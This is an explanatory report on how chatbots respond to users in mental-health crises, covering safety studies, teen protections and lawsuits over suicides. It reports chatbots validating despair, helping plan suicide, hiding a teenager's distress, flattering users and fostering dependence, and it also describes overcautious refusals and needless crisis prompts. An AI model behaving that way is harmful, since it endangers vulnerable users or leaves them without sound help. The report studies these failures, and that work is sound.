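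ChatGPT can also move a sensitive conversation to a model that OpenAI considers safer. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes plans to use reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The move can't help if the software doesn't detect that the conversation is sensitive.

Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert if they may be at serious risk of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), when the monitoring software detects such a risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that it is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up. The message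 does not include any of the conversation.

This might get the man's sister to call him, but only if he had nominated her beforehand and she had accepted. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) points out that someone already in crisis may struggle to set the feature up. An hour can also be too long in an emergency.

### Thirty questions, a hundred times each

In 2025, McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, tested how chatbots answer questions about suicide. They had 13 psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rate 30 questions by how risky a direct answer would be, from very low for national statistics to very high for advice on making an attempt succeed. They then put each question 100 times to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots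 safe for suicide risk assessment?*

All three chatbots refused every very-high-risk question. But ChatGPT answered one of the high-risk questions every time, a researcher told the Harvard Gazette in *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). Gemini was so cautious that it directly answered only 25% of the very-low-risk questions, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds*. The review found a similar pattern across four studies: chatbots responded adequately when the risk was very low or very high, but failed in between.

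Cantor, Huang and colleagues repeated the test in March 2026 on five newer models: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Meta's Llama 4 Scout (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). They used each company's public website and its application programming interface (API), which other businesses use to build products on the model.

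The chatbots directly answered 4.6% of very-high-risk questions and 48.4% of high-risk ones on their websites, compared with 24.8% and 80.1% through the API. A company that builds a game or a companion on one of these models may therefore get a chatbot with weaker safeguards than the public version, unless it adds its own protections. Newer models were not always stricter. ChatGPT and Gemini sometimes answered very-high-risk questions on their websites, although the versions in the 2025 study had refused them all.

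A direct answer is sometimes the right one, as when someone says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. Claude's website answered directly in all 100 attempts and Grok's in none, though Grok always did through the API. Grok's website may still have offered some help, because a reply that Cantor and colleagues classed as indirect could mention a crisis line. A chatbot could get a perfect score for caution by refusing to talk to anyone in distress, but Cantor and colleagues warn that such refusals may do harm.

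### Distress that comes out slowly

People seldom start a conversation with a question that would worry a psychiatrist, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly give someone a hotline at first and then, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its rules.

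Several things could make a chatbot respond poorly to danger late in a long conversation. A model writes each reply from the text of the conversation so far, so a worrying remark from an hour ago may be a few words among thousands. That text includes its own earlier replies, and a model tends to continue in the same manner. If it has been acting as a friend who never disagrees, it is likely to keep doing so. If developers train it mostly on short exchanges, it also sees few examples of how to respond when danger appears late in a long one.

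For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, had testers pose as teenagers. Several chatbots often gave appropriate, scripted replies to clear statements of distress, but did much worse in longer conversations, where they missed hints and went off topic.

Peart and colleagues ran a more controlled test in June and July 2026. They wrote the user's side of an everyday conversation, 21 messages long, about topics such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as poor sleep, loss of appetite and avoiding friends. No single sign amounted to a crisis. Some conversations had all five signs in the last message, while others had one in every fifth message. Two community mental health workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond in each case,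 from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. The table shows how often the chatbot's last reply met that standard.

| Model | All five signs in the last message | Signs spread across the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The 3% figure for GPT-5.5 understates how often it responded to users' distress. It suggested some kind of support in 71% of the conversations with scattered signs of distress, but the support workers nearly always wanted a firmer response. Grok 4.3 did worse, failing to acknowledge the distress in 57% of these conversations.

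Both versions of the conversation were equally long, so length alone can't explain the drop. The models did worse because they had to put the signs together. Peart and colleagues cite a separate experiment on length, in which Kalinich and colleagues inserted statements into real therapy transcripts at different points, up to 200 turns in. Models flagged suicidal thoughts less reliably when these appeared later in the transcript.

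Peart and colleagues used a Claude model to grade the replies, and it might have favoured the other Claude models. One of the researchers also graded 80 replies, and her grades closely matched the model's, so bias probably doesn't explain such large gaps. The researchers suggest that the companies' written guidelines may matter more. Anthropic instructs Claude to protect the user's interests and offer information the user would want but hasn't asked for, while OpenAI's guidelines give more weight to what the user requested. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the guidelines.

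OpenAI's own results are far better. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had selected as likely to cause failures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported a further 50% improvement in safe replies to long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gives no starting level, so the rate of safe replies could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The same update introduced safety summaries, short temporary notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later chat.

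These figures don't necessarily conflict with the 3%. OpenAI tested for acute danger, while Peart and colleagues tested for a series of smaller warning signs. Peart and colleagues also used the API, without the summaries and other protections that ChatGPT adds. Measuring how much those protections help would require testing ChatGPT itself with scattered warning signs.

### Companion apps in a simulated crisis

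Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and FAR.AI tested companion apps and general chatbots with the same simulated users. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes 960 conversations of 20 turns each, collected from the chatbots' public versions between May and July 2026. An LLM played six people, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, who were thinking about suicide or planning it. GPT-5.4 checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as shaming the user, discouraging contact with other people or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for professional care.

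| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The therapist character did slightly worse than the bully. Grok's replies showed full recognition of the risk in 85% of conversations, but it still behaved harmfully in most of them, so detecting a crisis does not ensure a safe response.

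The difference grew when the simulated user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. Replika's average rose from 6 harmful instances per conversation to 18, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Liao and colleagues caution that GPT-5.4 may label more replies as harmful when the subject is more explicit, though this would not explain why GPT-5.5's average fell.

The exact percentages are uncertain because six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours but not the labels GPT-5.4 assigned. GPT-5.4 also graded GPT-5.5, a closely related model. The simulated users wrote partly in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, which some models may handle badly. Even so, the gap between 10% and more than 75% is too wide for grading errors alone to explain.

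### ChatGPT with a teenager's account

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features that switch on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports on more than 4,000 prompts that testers sent before and after the launch, and rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18.

Three child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. On a 13-year-old's account, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to these prompts before the launch and 23% after it. The share of replies that offered any professional resource barely changed, from 77% to 74%, and the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. For prompts about suicide and self-harm alone, the share that named a hotline fell from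 88% to 77%.

Clinicians judged much of the advice sound. For example, ChatGPT refused to help a girl hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother and told her to see a paediatrician. But while almost every reply to a serious prompt before the launch included a question, such as whether the teenager felt faint at that moment, only 13% did afterwards. An hour into one conversation about disordered eating, ChatGPT asked the tester to rate it on the App Store.

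OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new mode may not be the reason some results got worse.

#### Alerts that seldom arrive

Parents who link their account to their child's can get an alert about suicide, self-harm or, since August, eating disorders. Common Sense Media's testers set up more than a dozen new linked accounts and had explicit conversations on these subjects for up to an hour, but they got no alerts. They got four alerts on two older accounts, which they used for weeks. Two arrived before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the launch arrived within an hour.

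A teen safety test of ChatGPT triggered only two parent alerts across 450 prompts (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). This isn't a detection rate, because only 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource and no parent would want a separate alert for each one. OpenAI disputes the findings. It told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the new accounts had been linked for less. Others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

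Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on weeks of troubling conversations rather than on how serious any one of them is. That may be right, but four alerts are too few to establish it. The test does show that parents can't assume all is well just because they haven't received an alert. Common Sense Media also found that apps built for teenagers' mental health telephoned a parent within 15 minutes of similar disclosures, so faster alerts are technically possible, at least for a smaller service.

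#### Age estimates and break reminders

Most of these protections depend on knowing a user's age. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would estimate age from signals such as the topics people discuss and when they are active. Common Sense Media's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about middle school, summer camps and puberty. ChatGPT never switched to the teen version, even after acknowledging that the user was 13. Age estimation might work better on accounts with a longer history. Common Sense Media's *Grok AI Chatbot Not Safe for Teens* (2026) also criticises how poorly Grok identified users under 18.

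Break reminders were also rare. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers saw two, both in chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions split across several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of one conversation rather than the total time a teenager spends with ChatGPT. The tests provide no evidence on whether people who see a reminder take a break.

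Parental controls can help only families that use them. Based on experience with social media, Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that most families don't understand or adopt such controls.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI

Peart and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, in which Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Later Claude models also did comparatively well in outside tests. But these results may not be due to the model alone, because Cantor and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered many risky questions through the API that it refused on Anthropic's website.

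The outside evidence on Google and Meta is less favourable. In the Singapore study, Gemini ranked between the safest chatbots and the companion apps. Common Sense Media's *Major AI Chatbots Unsafe for Teen Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all improved at responding to explicit talk of suicide but still failed to recognise other mental health conditions in teenagers. Llama 4 Maverick's low scores come from tests through the API, so they may not apply to Meta's own app.

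Character.AI went furthest by announcing an end to open-ended role-play for under-18s. Liao and colleagues' results support the restriction, since companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful instances per conversation with simulated teenagers who were thinking about suicide, compared with 4.2 for general chatbots. But like other age limits, it protects only the teenagers whom the company identifies as under 18, and none of these studies compared young people's wellbeing before and after the change.

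All of these tests describe particular models in 2025 or the first nine months of 2026, and companies have already replaced many of them.

### What the safeguards cost

Chatbots also fail users when they treat every sad remark as an emergency. The review of suicide risk assessments describes a study in which GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran it assessed, however mild the case. ChatGPT for Teens offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD, although the clinicians judged that none of the questions needed one. Teenagers who get a hotline number with every answer may start to ignore it, even when they need it.

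Experts also disagree about which replies are desirable. When OpenAI had clinicians judge chatbot replies, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a company can't train a model to satisfy all of them.

With alerts and human review, someone else learns about a conversation the user thought was private. OpenAI limits this by leaving transcripts out of its messages to trusted contacts, and in August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. An alert can also reach the wrong person. One of Common Sense Media's test characters was a 14-year-old with an abusive father, and the tester wrote that her father would hurt her if ChatGPT contacted him. The testers counted the missing alert as a failure, but it might have protected a real girl in that position. Age checks also reduce privacy, because an adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for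 a teenager has to prove their age through an outside verification company.

People who resent being monitored or refused can switch to another chatbot, though none of these studies measured how many do. In the Singapore study, GPT-5.5 produced five or more instances of harmful behaviour in about one in six simulated crises, while Replika did so in about three in four, so someone who switched from GPT-5.5 to Replika could be much worse off.

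An abrupt refusal may also discourage people from asking anyone for help. Peart and colleagues cite interviews with women who had suffered domestic abuse, some of whom stopped seeking help after a dismissive response from a doctor. A chatbot that ends the discussion with a stock sentence might have the same effect, though this is untested. Chatbots could also give fuller replies. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a study in which only 4% of chatbots' answers to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice.

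Taking away a companion chatbot can also hurt users. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants grew sadder about parting with the AI as the end approached, even though they had used it for only a month. A teenager who has confided in one character for a year may find the loss much harder. This doesn't justify leaving a harmful product running, but it is a reason to give users notice and help them find other support.

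### Does it help to be told that a chatbot isn't human?

OpenAI says that ChatGPT's reminders to teenagers may "make clear that ChatGPT is an AI tool". Such a reminder could be an important correction for someone who has come to believe that a character is conscious. But most people already know they are talking to an AI and become attached anyway. Reminding a lonely person of this could make them feel lonelier, particularly if they have just confided something painful.

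Believing that they are talking to a machine could also make users confide more. Peart and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had a clinical interview with an animated character. Those who believed it was fully automated were less afraid of disclosing things, and showed their sadness more openly, than those who believed they were interacting with a person. This openness might help a chatbot detect a crisis, or it might deepen the user's reliance on the chatbot.

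No study described here randomly assigned lonely users to get reminders and followed them long enough to see whether they ended up better off. Until one does, it seems wiser for a chatbot to say what it is and encourage the person to turn to other people in the same reply. ChatGPT does this in an example published by OpenAI. When a user says they prefer talking to AI, it replies that it is there to add to the good things people give them, not to replace those people. However, when Common Sense Media's testers said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it sympathised with the friends' concern, then added, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

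## What have families' lawsuits over suicides established?

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue her claim that a chatbot had led her son to suicide. The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether she was right. Many more families have since sued OpenAI in California. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, describes them as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

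### What each stage of a lawsuit proves

A complaint is the document that starts a civil case. In it, the plaintiff (the person suing) alleges what happened and which laws the defendant broke. Nobody has tested these allegations yet, and the plaintiff's lawyers may have picked a few chat messages out of thousands. A complaint proves only that someone has made an accusation. The defendant's written answer is just as one-sided.

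The defendant can ask the judge to throw out the case at the start, through a motion to dismiss or, in California's state courts, a demurrer. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and decides whether it would amount to a breach of the law. If the case continues, the family has a valid legal argument but hasn't yet had to prove any facts. The case can then go on to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

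A settlement ends a case by agreement, usually for money and without any admission of fault. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would cost more and attract bad publicity. A verdict is better evidence, since a jury has heard both sides and decided which account is more likely. But it concerns one person and one version of a chatbot, and another jury could disagree.

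### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that his long, intimate conversations with the app's characters had led to his death. She also sued Google and the app's two founders, who had just returned to Google under a $2.7 billion deal, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

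Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the case. The judge disagreed and let most of the claims proceed, including those against Google (Campbell, 2025, *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*).

The judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, so the company could have raised the argument again later, with more evidence. She did not rule that a chatbot's output can never be protected, though some news reports made the ruling sound broader.

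The case settled before the court reached the merits, according to the legal news site Mondaq, so the court never decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. The lawsuit may still have changed the product. Character.AI altered its safety practices and barred children from its chatbots after the litigation, according to *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*, a May 2026 New York Times article in The Star.

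Character.AI announced in October 2026 that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, so any family with an unresolved claim may have to seek payment alongside its other creditors. The pause does not automatically protect Google or the founders.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that spring, aged 16. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

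The Raines allege that ChatGPT went from helping Adam with homework to validating his despair, isolating him from his family and helping him plan his death. In their complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, they write that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed".

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and argued that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. It also argued that the Raines' demand that ChatGPT stop discussing self-harm would violate the First Amendment. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*, a summary of other outlets' reports, adds that the company pointed to more than 100 crisis prompts in the conversations and to Adam's existing risk factors.

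OpenAI can cite the crisis prompts as proof that its safeguards worked and repeatedly directed Adam to help. The Raines can reply that a system that detected danger more than 100 times should have done something other than carry on the conversation. A jury would need to see the messages between the prompts.

### The November 2025 suits

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concern people who died by suicide: Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, and the adults Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. In the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin say that ChatGPT harmed their mental health.

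The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025). Some also allege assisted suicide, and the Shamblins allege manslaughter. These are civil cases, so nobody faces prison. The plaintiffs use the criminal laws to support a claim of negligence, arguing that a company that breaks a law meant to protect people has failed to take reasonable care.

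In February 2026 a judge placed 12 cases, including Raine and these seven, under common management in San Francisco (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. Common management saves both sides from questioning the same witnesses 12 times, but the order also paused every case until a new judge took over. The judge did not rule on who is right in any of the cases.

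The plaintiffs' lawyers summarised eight of the cases in a memorandum that shows why such filings need careful reading. They attribute nearly every case to "AI-related delusional disorder" in almost identical words. They give Enneking's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another, and list a wrongful-death claim for Madden, who is alive. The memorandum is clearly not a set of clinical findings, though these errors don't make its allegations false.

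### The cases of 2026

By July 2026 OpenAI faced about two dozen such suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number could soon reach 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in one week of October, private plaintiffs filed five complaints against OpenAI and eight state attorneys general filed their own. One of the private suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

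Not all of the lawsuits allege suicide. Sam Nelson, a student, died in May 2025 after taking drugs and alcohol. His parents say that ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs but later gave him personalised advice. They are suing for wrongful death and the unauthorised practice of medicine. OpenAI replied that the version he used is no longer available and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

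The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025 after her son killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and directed them at her, Fortune reported. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause a related suit because the Adams case in state court covered similar ground. The judge refused in April 2026, for reasons given in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He decided only that both cases could run at the same time.

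A family is suing Google over its chatbot, Gemini. Their lawyers' web page, EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), says that Gemini appeared in Google search on a 13-year-old girl's school laptop in December 2025, and that by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The lawyers allege that Gemini diagnosed her with severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress, and that neither her parents nor her school got an alert. The girl survived. Her family filed the suit on 4 November 2026, and it is now in federal court in California, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

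### Is a chatbot a product or speech?

Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective blender can be liable for an injury even if the company was careful. Courts generally don't apply this rule to the ideas in a book. Alexandra Lahav, a law professor at Cornell, told The New York Times that the chatbot cases are "on the line between speech and a product".

If OpenAI persuades a court that ChatGPT is a service, the Raines' strict liability claims will fail, but they could still sue for negligence, which applies to services too. They would then have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

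The First Amendment argument could hurt the families' case more. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, compares chatbots to books and their engineers to authors, and argues that the engineers' choices about what a chatbot produces deserve protection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a critic of the lawsuits who says people should be able to create works without fearing liability for harm that only "a tiny fraction of the audience" commits.

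But a chatbot replies to one person, who may have just mentioned suicide, while an author writes the same words for every reader and can't see who is in distress. Protection also has limits. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, points out in the same article that some states make it a crime to tell someone to kill themselves.

One possible compromise is to treat the app's features as a product and its words as speech. The Florida judge let the claims about Character.AI's design go ahead, although according to Mondaq it is still an open question whether the chatbot is a "product". The compromise works well for age checks, parental alerts and time limits, but badly for sycophancy, which results from training but exists only in what the chatbot writes.

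### Design defect and failure to warn

California has two main tests for a defective design. A design is defective if it makes the product less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The second test usually depends on whether the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost.

Plaintiffs can cite tests by Liao and colleagues in which some chatbots behaved harmfully far less often than others with simulated users in crisis, which suggests that safer designs are possible. But those models came out in 2026, and a court must ask what OpenAI could have done when it released GPT-4o in 2024.

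The plaintiffs' lawyers say all eight cases in their memorandum involve harm in or after April 2025, the month OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. But OpenAI soon withdrew the update, and the plaintiffs blame GPT-4o more generally, so they would still have to show that the defect was present in the conversations at issue.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company knew, or should have known, of a danger that users would not expect, and that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. The plaintiff doesn't have to propose a better design. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. If it had told parents earlier, they might have supervised a child more closely. A warning might have changed little for an adult already attached to a chatbot.

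### Does suicide break the chain of causation?

A plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct contributed to the death, and that the link is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the link. Exceptions include cases where the defendant caused the mental state that led to the suicide, or had a special duty to protect the person, as a psychiatric hospital does.

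The families base their claims on both the chatbot's design and what it wrote. If ChatGPT fostered a delusion or encouraged a plan, the families can argue that it caused the suicide. OpenAI can answer that the person was already ill and would have died anyway.

In California, families can generally prove causation by showing that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the death, even if it was not the only cause. This matters because Goldman thinks, reasonably, that tracing a suicide to "a single cause is just not possible in most cases". A person's existing vulnerability does not automatically excuse the defendant either, although it makes the chatbot's contribution harder to prove.

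Whether the company could have foreseen the harm matters too. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues in a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That argument is weaker when a user has told the chatbot outright that they are thinking about suicide.

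Courts can decide a case without the large studies that scientists would need. A jury considers one person's messages, medical history and last days, and decides what probably happened. Its verdict wouldn't show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate.

### Does Section 230 cover text that a model wrote?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts something dangerous on a forum, an injured reader generally can't sue the forum over it. The protection doesn't cover content that the company helped create.

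OpenAI invoked Section 230 in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, according to Particle.news. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that the law doesn't apply because OpenAI is itself the publisher of what ChatGPT writes. Calo's reading seems better for a conversation like Adam's, since no other person wrote the replies. Newspaper columnists are responsible for their columns even though they also learn from other people's writing, which weakens a company's possible argument that its model only recombines text written by others in response to the user's prompt.

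Other products are less clear-cut. Users created most of the characters on Character.AI, so they helped shape the replies. The Gemini tool in the Emma case is part of a search engine, and its answers might mix quotations from web pages with text it generated.

Courts have also begun to hear other claims over AI-written text. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court refused to dismiss a defamation suit against Google over false statements by its AI. Defamation has its own rules, so that decision won't settle the suicide cases.

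### Can the company blame the user for breaking its rules?

OpenAI also argues that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his death, according to Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025). A company's terms of use can forbid people from seeking help with self-harm or getting around safeguards. If a user breaks these terms, the company can argue that it never offered the product for that purpose.

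Misuse is a stronger defence when the company could not have expected it. OpenAI had trained its models to respond to people who mention self-harm, so it expected some users to mention it. Its defence would be stronger if a user had worked hard to defeat the safeguards, such as by repeatedly presenting a real plan as fiction. Even then, a court might ask how easily the deception worked.

Another difficulty is that American law often lets children withdraw from contracts. And the terms that Adams's son accepted can't bind her, because she wasn't the one talking to ChatGPT.

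### Designed dependence or failed safeguards?

Most of these plaintiffs allege both a harmful design and a lack of protection, so one claim can still succeed if the other fails.

| Case | Allegation about the design | Allegation about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Raine and the seven suits of November 2025 | Memory, human-like manner, sycophancy and constant availability fostered dependence | Too little safety testing, weak guardrails and no warning |
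| Nelson | Sycophancy led the chatbot to endorse bad ideas | It stopped refusing questions about drugs |
| Emma v. Google | Gemini coached the girl to hide her distress | Parents and school got no alert |
| California man with bipolar disorder | The chatbot drove him deeper into delusions | A lack of safeguards allowed this |

The last row comes from Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, which reports a man's 2026 lawsuit over an attempted suicide. He emphasizes missing safeguards more than the Raines do, but he also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him.

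News coverage can make a case look simpler than it is. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026), which appears to cover the same suit, instead describes the claim as the chatbot's failure to do enough to prevent the death.

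The allegations of designed dependence come closest to manipulation. Tech Justice Law, which represents several families, describes a "manipulative, humanlike design" in its account of Enneking's case. The plaintiffs described here allege that OpenAI and Google accepted the danger when they chose features that kept people talking, but none alleges that anyone at either company wanted a user to die. The alleged conduct resembles Klenk's idea of manipulation through indifference, in which someone pursues an effect without caring whether the method respects people's reasons.

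But indifference may not be enough for every legal claim. Four of the families cite California's law on assisted suicide, which covers deliberate aid or encouragement, not mere carelessness. It is unclear how a court would decide that a program's reply was deliberate encouragement. Design-defect claims avoid this problem because they concern the product rather than anyone's intentions. A family could therefore win without proving manipulation, for example by showing that a parental alert would have saved their child.

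The alleged motive for GPT-4o's manner can't have been income from existing ads, because OpenAI designed it in 2024 and didn't start testing ads in ChatGPT until February 2026. Subscriptions and growth would still have given the company a reason to keep people using the chatbot.

### What the logs and internal documents show

The public has seen mostly quotations from chat logs, rather than complete logs. Families can often get the conversations from the person's phone or account, and their lawyers quote the worst messages. OpenAI gave the court full transcripts of Adam's conversations, but under seal, so the public can't read them.

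Even an accurate quotation or count can leave out important context. Mathias Habib's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes ChatGPT made Mathias think someone of his character was bound to suffer. The count doesn't show who introduced the words or what ChatGPT wrote about them.

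There is even less public evidence for the claims about what executives knew. The November 2025 plaintiffs cite internal warnings about GPT-4o, and Emma's lawyers allege that Google's executives knew their December 2025 model was their most dangerous yet. If such warnings exist, discovery should produce them. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to question at least 20 company employees and collect terabytes of records. Those records could show whether OpenAI's staff measured emotional dependence before releasing GPT-4o, and whether the company rejected a proposal for a safer version.

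## How does consumer protection law apply to a manipulative chatbot?

Consumer protection law in the United States and Europe already forbids much of what the bookseller's chatbot does. It fits the companion app less well because legislators wrote most of its tests for sales, and a man who keeps talking to the app isn't buying anything by doing so. Still, a government agency often has an easier task than a bereaved family because it can act without proving that a chatbot harmed a particular person.

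### Deception and unfairness in American law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and applies separate tests for unfairness and deception.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a deception case needs a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does or decides. The agency doesn't have to show that the seller meant to deceive anyone. It also doesn't have to prove actual injury (Fair, 2019).

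Unfairness is harder to prove. Under Section 5(n) of the Act, quoted in *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024), a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Congress added this wording in 1994. According to the FTC's account, it misused its unfairness power in the 1970s to attack whatever it thought violated "public policy", and later used the power so rarely that it became a last resort.

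Deception law can therefore cover a process harm alone, while unfairness law needs an outcome harm, or at least a likely one.

States have their own consumer protection statutes, many modelled on Section 5. State attorneys general enforce them, and most states also let consumers sue, which the federal Act does not. But a private plaintiff often has to show a purchase or a loss of money, so someone who used a free chatbot may be unable to sue under a statute that the attorney general can still enforce.

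### The sponsored book under American law

The bookseller's claim that only two copies remain is an easy case because it is false, a reasonable customer would believe it, and it is likely to hurry her decision. The bookseller would be just as responsible if the model had generated the false number without anyone intending it to.

Showing that the hidden payment is deceptive takes more argument. An FTC (2016) statement on advertising that looks like something else applies the same deception test to an ad's format, so a paid recommendation that looks like impartial advice can mislead through its format. The bookseller could argue that customers expect a shop to promote what it wants to sell, but a customer who expects that may still not guess that a publisher paid for this particular answer. She might well give the advice less weight if she knew.

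In 2020 the FTC reached a $350,000 settlement with LendEDU, a website that called its rankings of student loans objective while selling the top places to lenders. A chatbot that describes itself as unbiased while selling its recommendations would be in much the same position. The agency would have a weaker case if the chatbot made no such claim.

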